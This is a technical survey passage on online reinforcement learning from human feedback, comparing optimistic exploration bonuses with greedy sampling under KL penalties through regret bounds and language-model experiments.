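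times a polynomial in R_max, log T and the number of responses, plus a term that does not grow as a power of T. W now has a more general meaning: when people strongly prefer one response to another, the reference model gives the preferred one at least 1/W of the other's probability. For W = 10,000 and β = 0.02, the factor W^β is only 1.2. With the reference model as a fixed opponent, the second example implies regret that grows at least in proportion to W, as long as W is below exp(R_max)/2.

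The theorem covers only a finite list of responses with no prompts, and the algorithm learns about each response separately. With 100 responses, R_max = 1 and no KL penalty, the bound is of order 11,000√T. Even if the hidden constants are 1, this exceeds the largest possible regret for the first 120 million rounds. A language model has far more responses and would need to generalise between them. Li and Yan leave the extension to prompts open. They also conjecture that any algorithm whose bound avoids the exponential factors must have regret that grows faster than √T.

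### Exploring on the chance of winning

The second example illustrates a wider problem with large reward ranges. Converting an error in win probability into an error in reward means dividing by the slope of the logistic function, which for a lead of R_max is about exp(−R_max). Wide ranges are common in practice because a question with one correct answer can have responses that almost never lose to the others. Xie and colleagues asked whether any practical online method could avoid this exponential dependence on R_max. Chen, Chen and colleagues answer yes with the SE-POPO algorithm.

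Its inner loop, POPO, keeps one policy π_sam as a fixed opponent for T rounds. In each round the current policy writes one response and π_sam writes the other. POPO then fits a reward by minimising L(r) − α · G(r), where

G(r) = E[σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))], with y from π_r and y′ from π_sam.

G is the win rate the best policy for r would have against the opponent if r were true. When a response's plausible lead rises from 5 to 10, a reward bonus increases by 5, but the win rate rises only from 99.3% to 99.995%, so POPO gains little by pursuing the larger lead. Apart from a term for the KL penalty, POPO's regret, measured in lost win rate against π_sam, is of order √(dT), and it contains no factor exponential in R_max.

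SE-POPO repeats the inner loop about R_max times, using each result as the next opponent, because a policy can have a high win rate against a weak opponent without being good. Suppose the opponent's response to some prompt has a reward 10 below the best response's. The best response would beat it almost every time, so a new response with nearly the same win rate must also be much better than the opponent's. If the new response wins 95% of the time, its reward is higher by log 19, about 2.9. The next loop starts from this stronger opponent, so comparisons against it can distinguish responses that all beat the old one.

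Once the new response is at most 1 ahead of its opponent, its shortfall in reward is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win rate. The proof shows that, with high probability, each loop brings the opponent at least 1 closer to the best response until the gap is at most 1. The chance that the final opponent is still too weak is of order R_max²·√(d/T), and a weak opponent can cost up to R_max. To keep that cost below ε, each loop needs about d·R_max⁶/ε² comparisons, which gives a total of order

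d·R_max⁷·log(|ℛ|/δ)/ε².

At R_max = 10, the factor R_max⁷ is 10^7. The corresponding factor for XPO is the square of exp(2R_max), or exp(4R_max), which is about 2 × 10^17.

The guarantee requires two awkward assumptions. In the main theorem, the win probability must be a linear function of d features of the two responses. A reward that is linear in a few features does not satisfy this under the Bradley-Terry model, and d may have to be very large. Chen, Chen and colleagues extend the result to general function classes using a more abstract measure of complexity. The KL weight β must also shrink faster than 1/√T, which puts it below 0.001 for a million rounds, much smaller than the values developers use. The theorem therefore covers how fast the algorithm approaches the highest reward, but not how it behaves with a fixed penalty.

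The version for language models is simpler. Computing G exactly requires new responses from the policy during every update, which proved too slow. Reweighting old responses to imitate new ones led to very poor results. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore keep only the part of the bonus that concerns the opponent's responses,

E[σ(−β log[π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)])],

and prove that this costs little when β is small. Maximising this term lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, much as XPO's extra term does, but the logistic function limits how far it can go.

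### Bonuses that explore nothing

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the usual derivation of these bonuses does not produce optimism. When there is no calibration policy, adding a constant to every reward can raise the bonus J⋆(r) without limit, but it changes neither the fit to the labels nor the best policy. The bonus therefore does not favour any policy over another, and the resulting policy is the same as the one learned from the labels alone.

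Training a reward model in small steps can be counterproductive. The derivative of J⋆(r) with respect to a response's reward is π_r(y | x), the probability that the best policy for r gives that response. Before any labels arrive, this is close to the reference model's probability. A gradient step on the bonus therefore raises the reward of a response with 90% probability nine times as much as that of a response with 10% probability, and the policy moves further towards what the reference model already favours.

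If a different divergence replaces the usual KL penalty, the pull no longer depends on how one trains the model. For example, reversing the direction of the KL divergence changes the bonus to −KL(π_ref ‖ π), up to a constant factor. This bonus is highest when the policy equals the reference model. Li, Oh and Li prove similar results for a wide family of divergences.

The criticism applies to the uncalibrated formula, but the losses that VPO and XPO minimise do push the policy away from common responses. Li, Oh and Li accept this and treat both losses, along with SELM's, as special cases of their correction.

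Their rule is that a bonus should push a response's probability up more strongly the less often past policies have written it. For practical reasons they use the reference model as a stand-in for the past policies. Under the usual KL penalty the corrected bonus is

E[u(π(y | x))], with y from π_ref,

where u can be any decreasing function whose values exceed 1. The choice u = 1 − log π gives XPO's term. The new versions, without constants, are −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π). All of them reduce the probability of responses that the reference model tends to write, which leaves more for the others.

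The correction makes the bonus push in the right direction, but the bonus still does not depend on which responses people have judged. The experiments apply the bonus only to rejected responses, so that it does not make preferred ones less likely. DPO already lowers the probability of rejected responses relative to preferred ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from exploration.

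### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, bring back the design matrix. Their method, DEPO, describes each response by the average of the reference model's last-layer activations, compressed to 512 numbers by a fixed random projection. With ψ for the difference between two responses' features and V_t for the design matrix of all past differences, the bonus for a pair is

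b_t = c_t · √(ψᵀV_t⁻¹ψ).

DEPO adds the term b_t to the policy's implied reward difference in POPO's win-rate formula, which gives an unfamiliar pair a higher optimistic chance of winning. A 512 × 512 matrix is small enough to update after every comparison.

The regret bound, measured in win rate, is of order d√T, but it again includes a factor exponential in the reward scale. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also prove a bound of order √(dT/g), with the same exponential factor, for tasks where the comparisons cover every direction of feature space by at least g on average. This second bound is never better than the first, although they present it as an improvement for diverse tasks. Because ψ has length at most 1, its average squared length, which is at least d·g, cannot exceed 1. So g is at most 1/d, and √(dT/g) is at least d√T.

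The practical loss weakens the bonus further. Like the loss used by Chen, Chen and colleagues, it avoids sampling new responses during an update and keeps only the term for the opponent's past responses. This removes the part that would reward the policy for writing something unfamiliar, so b_t can only change how strongly the loss pushes on each old response. The multiplier c_t is set so that a typical b_t is 0.02, and adding 0.02 inside the logistic function changes its slope by at most about 2%. The published formula also lacks the minus sign that POPO has in front of the log-ratio, so the term as written would raise the probability of the opponent's responses.

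### What the experiments measured

Chen, Chen and colleagues tested the choice of opponent without any bonus. They ran three rounds of DPO in two ways, once with both responses from the current policy and once with one of them from the reference model. The final win rates against the reference model were similar, at 91.2% and 89.4%, but the average reward was −0.02 for pairs from the current policy and −2.63 for pairs that included the reference model. (The paper's table swaps these two rewards, which contradicts its main results and discussion.) With the reference model as opponent, the policy learned to beat it and then improved little, as Li and Yan's second example would suggest. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found the same pattern with DEPO.

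Their main experiment compares four methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with another model supplying the preferences. The table gives win rates in per cent after three rounds. The first two columns use the preference model from training as the judge. The last column is AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge.

| Method | Held-out training prompts | AlpacaEval prompts, training judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
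|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 | 91.2 | 36.1 |
| XPO | 72.9 | 91.6 | 38.2 |
| POPO | 73.2 | 92.4 | 40.1 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 92.8 | 41.6 |

The order is the same in every column, but the gains over DPO are less than two points with the training judge. They reach four to five points only on AlpacaEval 2.0. Xie and colleagues warned that retraining with a different random seed can change the score on that benchmark by three to four points. Chen, Chen and colleagues report nearly the same scores for the first three methods. They argue that benchmarks with a different judge reveal little about how well an RLHF algorithm works, but their method has its largest gain on such a benchmark. The method also writes slightly longer answers than DPO, which they attribute to the exploration term. Their method scored best on four of nine academic tests, DPO on three and XPO on two.

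The corrected bonuses of Li, Oh and Li produce similarly small gains on ordinary prompts. With the usual KL penalty, the best version won 81.0% of comparisons with the starting model on Mistral, against 79.7% for XPO and 78.4% for DPO. On Llama, the best version reached 75.0%, against 74.2% for SELM and 73.1% for DPO. The new policies produced more responses that the reference model would seldom write, but the usual counts of distinct word sequences rose by less than 2%.

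The gains were larger when Li, Oh and Li made good answers rare, which is where exploration should matter most. From 17,000 mathematics problems, they removed the 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, could solve within two attempts. They then trained that model on the rest, using a program instead of a preference model to check the answers. Averaged over three mathematics tests, the model trained with DPO solved 56.9% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, while those trained with the new bonuses solved between 61.9% and 62.8%. However, the comparison did not include XPO or VPO, so it does not show whether the correction itself was needed.

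Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested the methods on programming problems, where the preferred program was the one that passed more test cases. DPO solved 57.6% of the easy problems and 14.5% of the medium ones on the first attempt. XPO and POPO beat DPO by less than one percentage point on each, while DEPO reached 62.5% and 18.8%. On hard problems, all four methods scored between 8.7% and 9.7%. If they trained with the published loss, DEPO's lead over POPO on the easy and medium problems is hard to attribute to its bonus, because the bonus in that loss changes the push on a typical response by at most about 2%.

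## Whether optimism is needed when the policy must stay near a reference model

In most experiments so far, bonuses have improved only slightly on plain DPO. One possible reason is that a language model explores without them. The greedy learner could give up on trajectory B after one bad label because its policy was deterministic. A policy trained under a KL penalty is random and always has some chance of producing any response that the reference model can produce. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this randomness is enough for regret to grow only as log T without a bonus.

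### Why a penalised policy keeps exploring

The limit follows from the closed form of the best policy, π_r = π_ref · exp(ηr)/Z. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then exp(ηr) lies between 1 and e^η. So does Z, which is an average of such terms. Therefore

e^(−η) ≤ π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ e^η

for every response and every candidate reward, including the wrong ones. At β = 1, even a badly mistaken reward model cannot push a response below 37% of its reference probability.

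Wu and colleagues' algorithm is XPO without the exploration term. It still compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference model, but the next policy is the best one under the maximum-likelihood reward.

### Why the regret is logarithmic

The penalty also limits the regret caused by small reward errors. A policy's regret in one round is exactly β · KL(π_t ‖ π⋆), by the formula that gave the closed form, and the divergence between two similar policies grows as the square of the difference between them. Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β = 1. If the fitted reward gap is 1.1 instead of 1, the round's regret is 0.001, and if it is 1.01, the regret is about a hundred times smaller. Without a penalty, a learner whose error makes it pick the worse response has regret equal to the full reward gap.

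In general, a round's regret is at most η times the average squared error of the fitted reward differences. The average is over an intermediate policy, the best one for some reward between the fitted and the true one. Wu and colleagues bound the sum of these errors with the eluder dimension. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* has a shorter argument that does without it:

1. After t labels, the squared error averaged over the policies that collected the data is at most of order log(|ℛ|T/δ)/t.
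2. The intermediate policy and every past policy are within a factor e^η of the reference model, so they are within e^(2η) of each other. The squared error under the intermediate policy is therefore at most e^(2η) times the average in step 1.
3. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is at most 1 + log T.

The regret is then at most of order

η · e^(2η) · log T · log(|ℛ|T/δ).

The usual √T bounds come from summing errors of order 1/√t without squaring them. The version by Wu and colleagues has the eluder dimension in place of log T. Their theorem states the exponential factor as e^η, but their proof gives e^(2η).

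The argument extends to preferences that no reward can represent. The target is then the von Neumann winner of a game in which the KL penalty applies to both players. A response's average chance of beating the winner replaces its reward, and since this chance also lies between 0 and 1, the same limits on the policy apply. Wu and colleagues obtain the first logarithmic bound for this case, with a factor as large as e^(9η) in the proof. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* reduces this factor to e^(3η).

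Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods in small simulations with six fixed responses, linear models and η = 1. For the Bradley-Terry model, the optimistic versions used a bonus based on the design matrix, at two strengths. For general preferences, the optimistic opponent was too hard to compute, so they used the best of a few sampled responses instead. In both cases the regret curves had nearly the same shape, and greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret.

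A bonus has little to do in such a problem. If the reference model treats the six responses alike, the opponent alone tries each of them about once in six rounds, whatever the current policy does. (The published recipe also draws every parameter uniformly between 0 and 1, which gives rewards that average about 3, outside the range the theorem assumes.)

### The exponential factor

At β = 0.1, e^η is about 22,000 and e^(2η) is about 485 million. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* gives explicit constants for numerical scores. With a million candidate rewards and δ = 5%, the bound falls below one unit of regret per round, which is the whole range of the reward, after about 420,000 labels at β = 1 and about 1.5 × 10^15 labels at β = 0.1. A wider reward range loosens the bound further, because η · R_max replaces η.

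Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary. A small example shows that greedy sampling cannot avoid exponential growth altogether. Suppose response A has reward 0, response B has reward 1, and the reference model writes B with probability e^(−η/2), which is 0.67% at β = 0.1. The best policy writes B 99.3% of the time and beats the reference model by 0.50 on the penalised objective. Until B appears in a comparison, the labels give no information about it, and a fit that rates the two responses equally leaves the policy at the reference model. B first appears after about 74 rounds on average. At β = 0.02, the loss per round is the same, but B takes about 36 billion rounds to appear. An optimistic learner would give the unseen response the highest possible reward and try it almost at once.

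*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) cites a 2024 lower bound as evidence that online RLHF needs some kind of exploration. Such results are compatible with logarithmic regret. For instance, the failure that Xie and colleagues proved for online DPO covers a number of rounds exponential in 1/β, and a regret bound containing e^(2η) allows for such a failure.

### What the regret leaves out

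Wu and colleagues count only the regret of the current policy. The reference model generates the other response in every round. If users see both responses, the average regret of the two grows in proportion to T unless the reference model is optimal.

The proof does not need the current policy's samples either. If both responses came from the reference model, step 2 would compare the intermediate policy with the reference model directly, and the factor would improve from e^(2η) to e^η. So the theorem shows that the reference model's responses are eventually informative enough, but not that the greedy policy collects better data than the reference model would.

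A more basic limitation is that regret is measured on the penalised objective. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on that objective may not have optimal regret in the reward itself. Consider again two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1. At β = 1, the best penalised policy produces the better response only 73% of the time. It has zero penalised regret, but over 10,000 rounds it earns about 2,700 fewer units of reward than a policy that always produces the better response.

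For a single prompt, let p be the reference probability of the response with the highest reward. A policy that always writes it pays a penalty of β log(1/p), so J(π⋆) is at least the highest reward minus that penalty. This gives, for any policy π,

highest reward − V(π) ≤ [J(π⋆) − J(π)] + β log(1/p).

If p is one in a million, the last term is 0.28 at β = 0.02. At β = 0.1 it is 1.4, which is too large to guarantee anything when rewards lie between 0 and 1. So β must be small to turn low penalised regret into high reward, but the greedy bound is weakest when β is small. If β shrank as 1/√T to make the last term vanish at the usual rate, the exponential factor would be e^(2√T).

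### Feature diversity instead of the exponential

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove the exponential factor by assuming that the data cover every direction of feature space. Their model of preferences is

Pr(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(φ(y_1)ᵀ Θ φ(y_2)),

where Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ, so swapping the responses turns a probability q into 1 − q. The model can represent cycles. If the feature vectors of three responses point 120 degrees apart in a plane, each response can beat the next.

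The goal is again the von Neumann winner of a penalised game, but the penalty can be any strongly convex function of the policy, meaning one whose curvature stays above a positive minimum. Let X be the greedy policy's shortfall against its toughest opponent and e the error in the estimate of Θ. When the policy plays against itself, the errors cancel, because the estimate also changes sign when the responses swap. The error therefore matters only to the extent that the toughest opponent differs from the policy, and the curvature of the penalty limits the square of that difference to order ηX. This gives, for some constant c,

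X ≤ c · (e · √(ηX) + e²),

so X is at most of order (1 + η)e². The error enters squared, as before, but the proof uses no closed form for the policy and no e^η.

What the closed form had also provided was coverage, and Lee and colleagues have to assume it. The second response in each comparison comes from an exploration policy whose features have an average square of at least C_min in every direction. The regret is then at most of order

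min{κηd⁴ · (log T)²/C_min, d² · √(κT/C_min) · log T}.

The second expression does not depend on η, so the bound remains usable when the penalty is weak, unlike the bound for Wu and colleagues' algorithm. But it is still loose. With ten features and the best possible values of κ and C_min (which is at most 1/d), it drops below T only after about 100 million labels, ignoring constants.

The exponential can also reappear through C_min. In the example with A and B, if each response has its own feature and the reference model serves as the exploration policy, C_min equals the probability of B, e^(−η/2). A better exploration policy avoids this, but half of all responses then come from a policy used only to explore, so the method's data collection is not greedy even though the policy it would deploy is.

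### Bounded regret for the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the expected regret of greedy RLHF stays below a constant however long it runs. This is a different regret. It measures how much true reward one would lose by choosing, for each prompt, the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. The random policy still writes both responses in each comparison, but their rewards do not count. The theorem has four conditions:

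- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward belongs to the class ℛ.
- ℛ is compact when the largest difference on any response measures the distance between two rewards, and each reward is continuous in the response.
- Under every reward in ℛ, and not only the true one, the best response to almost every prompt leads all others by at least a fixed margin.
- Each round finds the exact minimum of the loss.

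Because of the margin, any fit close enough to the truth ranks the right response first. The probability that the fit is not close enough falls exponentially with the number of labels, so its sum over all rounds is finite.

The margin condition rules out most reward models that people use, although Kang describes the conditions as minor and realistic. Suppose a model's weights can vary continuously from values that make response A the best to values that make response B the best. Somewhere in between, A and B tie, and the margin is zero. A linear model or neural network whose weights can vary freely therefore satisfies the condition only if the same response is best under every setting of the weights, in which case there is nothing to learn.

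The constant also grows exponentially in η, at least as fast as e^(4η) for rewards with a range of 1. At β = 0.1, e^(4η) is about 2 × 10^17. Kang's bound for a fixed batch of comparisons between the reference model's responses has no such factor, so these theorems give no reason to prefer the repeated loop.

Kang's simulation uses the six-response problem of Wu and colleagues, with an instance chosen so that the best response leads by at least 0.27 on all 20,000 prompts. For η = 1, 2 and 3, the regret per round was close to zero well before round 100. Kang acknowledges that the margin condition failed, because the fitted class included a reward function that gives all six responses the same value. Greedy sampling evidently works without that condition when the true margins are large.

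### Other divergences

For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is the average of f(π/π_ref) over the reference model's responses. The choice f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty. In their 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues study online RLHF with any f whose derivative is invertible and undefined at zero. The best policy is then

π_ref(y | x) · h(η(r(x, y) − λ(x))),

where h is the inverse of the derivative of f and λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Every response keeps some probability. The condition excludes total variation and the pure chi-squared divergence, f(u) = (u − 1)², but allows the sum of chi-squared and KL.

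Their optimistic algorithm, which follows the six steps of the loop, has regret of order

η · C_f · d_E · log(|ℛ|T/δ),

where C_f is the largest value of h′/h. It equals 1 for KL and is smaller for the sum of KL and chi-squared. No exponential factor appears for these penalties, and the proof shows what optimism contributes. If the optimistic reward is never below the true one, the squared error under the policy that is actually running bounds the regret. The proof does not need to convert errors from one policy to another, which was where greedy sampling picked up e^(2η).

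A second algorithm uses no bonus. It samples responses in proportion to π_ref · h′, which favours those whose probability would change most if the reward estimate changed. For KL, h′ equals h, so this is the current policy. In some rounds the algorithm instead tilts the sampling of one response towards high estimated rewards and of the other towards low ones. For a reward with d parameters, the learned policy's shortfall is of order d/T in the limit of many labels. This guarantee does not cover the early rounds, when the data may still lack a rare good response.

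That paper gives no theorem for plain greedy sampling. In a simulation with ten responses, greedy sampling was competitive, but the method based on h′ did better. Adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty also gave smaller shortfalls than KL alone, but the two penalties define different objectives, so this does not show that the policies earned more reward.

The formula for the best policy shows that, at η = 10, adding the chi-squared term to KL limits a response's probability to about 5 times its reference value, compared with 22,000 times for KL alone. The reference model's samples therefore cover the best policy much better. But a good response that the reference model writes once in a million times can then appear at most about five times in a million.

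### Penalty, coverage and the number of labels

Ji and colleagues work out how well any method can do in the simplest case, with K responses, no prompts and noisy numerical scores. Their optimistic algorithm adds a count-based bonus to each response's average score and uses the closed-form policy. Up to logarithms of K and 1/δ, its regret is at most of order ηK(log T)² if η ≤ √(T/K), and of order √(KT log T) otherwise. They also prove nearly matching lower bounds, so no algorithm can do much better in either case.

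The logarithmic rate therefore applies only with more than about η²K labels, whether or not there is a bonus. At β = 0.02, this is 2,500 labels per response. With fewer labels, the penalty is too weak to help and the √T limit applies.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* compares the greedy bound with an optimistic bound of order η · d_E · log(|ℛ|T/δ), where d_E is the eluder dimension. The greedy bound is smaller when e^(2η) · log T is below d_E. The table shows what these conditions require for rewards between 0 and 1.

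| β | Largest possible rise in a response's probability, e^η | Eluder dimension above which the greedy bound is smaller, for a million rounds | Labels per response before the logarithmic rate applies, η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 300,000 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 6.7 × 10^9 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^44 | 2,500 |

A smaller upper bound does not prove that an algorithm is better, and for a rich class of rewards both bounds may exceed T. However, the simulation in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* shows the same pattern. With three prompts, three responses and 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had lower regret at small and moderate η, and optimism had lower regret at large η, where the greedy policy could get stuck on poor responses. This simulation used scores for single responses, so there was no reference-model opponent to keep sampling the responses that the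 greedy policy neglected.

A rough calculation shows when a bonus can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a response's reward exceeds that of the usual responses by Δ, and the reference model writes it with probability p. The best penalised policy writes it often only if p · e^(Δ/β) exceeds about 1. Greedy sampling encounters it after about 1/p rounds. A bonus therefore helps mainly when 1/p is larger than the number of labels but smaller than e^(Δ/β). For Δ = 1 and β = 1, practically no response meets both conditions. At β = 0.1, none does once there are more than about 22,000 labels. At β = 0.02, the upper limit is 5 × 10^21, so greedy sampling can fail to ever produce a response that the best penalised policy would write often.

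Even then, a bonus reduces the number of labels needed but not necessarily the computation. Foster and colleagues' lower bound implies that finding a rare response can still take exponentially many samples from the model.

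## What repeated feedback achieves in language-model experiments

A language model trained in the repeated loop can improve for three reasons. The labels are fresh, meaning that people judge responses from the current policy instead of an older one. The algorithm can also use a model of uncertainty to decide which responses people should compare. Finally, an optimistic bonus makes the policy itself favour uncertain responses. Testing the bonus requires running the same loop with and without it. The experiments on VPO, XPO, SELM and COPO did this, and most of their gains over repeated DPO were no larger than the variation between retraining runs. Other experiments with repeated feedback report much larger gains, but they used no bonus, so those gains must come from fresh labels, uncertainty estimates or some other part of the training.

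### Anthropic's weekly updates

Anthropic, an AI company, ran an early large test with people. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with models of 52 billion parameters and choose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. They had found that their reward models became unreliable at high scores, where there were few examples. They therefore trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, and used the old and new labels together to train a new reward model and policy. They repeated this about weekly for five weeks, collecting 22,000 comparisons. Because RLHF makes a model's responses less varied, they kept several versions of the policy in use at once.

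Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final model to one trained without the weekly data. But the final model also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of two policies trained with identical settings. One learned from 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. The other learned from the same number, split equally among the original model, the weekly models, and a system that wrote several responses (usually 16) and kept the one an early reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

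This is good evidence that labels on better responses are more useful, and people both supplied the labels and judged the result. It does not isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture was also better than the original data for a different reason. The pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project. Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, in which case the later labels were also more accurate.

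### A main policy and an exploring policy

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, supplied a theory for this kind of loop with a KL penalty. Each round uses two policies. The main policy π_t is the best one for the reward fitted so far, without a bonus. The other, which they call the enhancer, exists only to make the comparisons informative. For rewards that are linear in d features, it is the policy π′ that maximises

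u(π′) = c · ‖φ(x, π′) − φ(x, π_t)‖_{Σ_t⁻¹},

summed over the round's prompts. Here φ(x, π) is the average feature vector of π's responses to prompt x, Σ_t is the design matrix of past feature differences, and c is a confidence radius. The enhancer must also satisfy β · KL(π′ ‖ π_t) ≤ u(π′), with both sides summed over the prompts, so it can move away from the main policy only as far as the uncertainty justifies.

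With high probability, the best policy π⋆ also meets this condition, so by the same argument as in Dueling RL, the pair being compared is at least as uncertain as the pair that limits the main policy's shortfall.

The algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about κ²d²/ε² comparisons, up to logarithms, in slightly more than d log d batches. For ten features that is 36 batches, few enough for a team that has to retrain a model each time. With scores between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, each batch has about 26,000 comparisons by the paper's formula, ignoring constants. (As in Dueling RL, the formula takes κ from single scores. With score differences, the number is about 91,000.)

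Nobody can compute the enhancer for a neural network, so developers use stand-ins. Xiong and colleagues list several: an earlier or later checkpoint of the same model, the same model with more random sampling, or the best of n responses according to a reward model. These produce two different responses, but none measures uncertainty. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) keeps the same two roles and warns that the main policy learns well only if new data keep arriving or the old data already have good coverage, which it describes as unlikely in practice.

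### New responses and new judgements

Fresh labels combine new responses with new judgements of them, and the main experiment of Xiong and colleagues makes it possible to separate their effects. UltraRM, an open reward model with 13 billion parameters, supplied all the labels and scored the results. Offline DPO learned from about 77,000 comparisons collected in advance. The iterative method started with 25,000 of these and collected another 52,000 over three rounds, each between a response from the current policy and one from the starting model. Offline DPO reached an average score of 2.15, and the iterative method reached 2.67.

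Another method reached 2.59 without any new labels from UltraRM. It fitted its own reward model to the offline comparisons and used that model to label new responses from a series of gradually improving policies. The policies improve gradually because the method imitates the best policy by accepting or rejecting sampled responses. If it sampled directly from the original model, with a typical reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, it would keep only about one response in 22,000. New responses without new UltraRM labels therefore achieved about 85% of the improvement over offline DPO. When GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts, the iterative method scored 65% against offline DPO and the method without new UltraRM labels scored 57%, but that is too few prompts to settle a difference of that size.

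In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often training used the newest policy to write responses. A fixed reward model scored responses to ordinary user requests, and a program checked answers to mathematics problems. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with two judges, and accuracy on the mathematics problems in Math500, all in per cent.

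| Updates before the newest policy takes over writing | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 47.4 |
| Never (offline) | 53.2 | 38.3 | 53.7 |
| 100 | not tested | not tested | 58.9 |
| 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | not tested |
| 1 (fully online) | 83.1 | 60.1 | 58.7 |

Offline training did much worse on the user requests, but a delay of ten updates made little difference, and in mathematics even a delay of 100 did no harm. The judge stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tested the effect of new responses, not of refitting a reward model.

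*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, gives evidence for the value of new human judgements. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta refitted the reward model whenever a new batch of human comparisons arrived. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted only 57% of the choices in October's batch of recorded conversations. After training on that batch as well, it predicted 72%. In December the same step raised accuracy from 62% to 74%. An old reward model can therefore be little better than chance on a new policy's responses, although part of the difference may come from new users and topics rather than from the new policy.

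### Four algorithms with simulated choices

The largest reported gain in label efficiency comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The experiments started from a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on example answers, and used 200,000 varied training prompts in batches of 64. Each prompt produces one label. A simulator provides the labels, using a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scores two responses, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into the probability that the first is preferred, and draws the winner at random according to that probability.

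They compared four algorithms:

- Offline RLHF collects all its labels on the starting model's responses, fits a reward model once, and then optimises the policy.
- Periodic RLHF retrains the reward model and the policy from their initial states after every 400 batches, using all the labels so far. The newest policy then writes the next responses.
- Online RLHF makes a small update to both models after every batch. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulator compares two of them chosen at random.
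- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but chooses the two responses whose comparison is most uncertain.

Periodic RLHF makes its first update only after 25,600 labels, so until then it is identical to offline RLHF. Comparing offline with online RLHF tests the combined effect of fresh labels and frequent small updates. Comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration tests the effect of the uncertainty model. None of the four methods adds a bonus to the reward that the policy maximises.

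Asghari and colleagues also tried to update the policy directly from the labels, as DPO does. Their best attempt improved on offline RLHF but performed much worse than the online version with a reward model. The optimistic training objectives for language models also mostly work without a separate reward model, which may be one reason their gains are smaller.

### Why online training collapsed

Online training first improved the policy's performance, which then collapsed after a certain number of batches. The update multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate of the response's chance of winning. If one response has a 70% chance of beating another, its gradient is multiplied by 0.2 and its opponent's by −0.2. A developer can delay the collapse by lowering the learning rate or return to a version saved before it, but both remedies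 gave worse results.

The solution was to add a small positive number ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, to every push. With ε = 0.05, for example, pushes of +0.2 and −0.2 become +0.25 and −0.15. With this change the policy kept improving at the original learning rate.

They do not explain why the nudge works. If the policy drew its responses from its full distribution, adding a constant to every push would not change the average gradient, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. But in the experiment the policy draws each token from only the five most probable ones, so the constant raises the total probability of those five at the expense of all other tokens. This could counteract a side effect of the negative pushes, which take probability away from the losing response without controlling where it goes.

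The update also penalises the policy for moving away from a running average of its own past weights. Since this average follows the policy, the penalty slows changes but does not limit how far the policy can eventually move from the starting model. The guarantees for greedy sampling require a fixed reference model, so they do not cover this algorithm.

### Choosing the most uncertain comparison

To estimate uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues attach an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model's last layer. Each member combines a network whose random weights stay fixed with a larger network that learns from the labels. Training makes the members agree on responses similar to those in the data, while the fixed random weights keep their predictions different on other responses. The ensemble increases the number of parameters by less than 5%.

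Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, every member predicts the chance that one response beats the other, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. If all members predict 50%, the result is uncertain, but the variance is zero because the members agree on the odds. If half the members predict 10% and the other half 90%, the variance is 0.16, and the label will show which half is closer to the truth.

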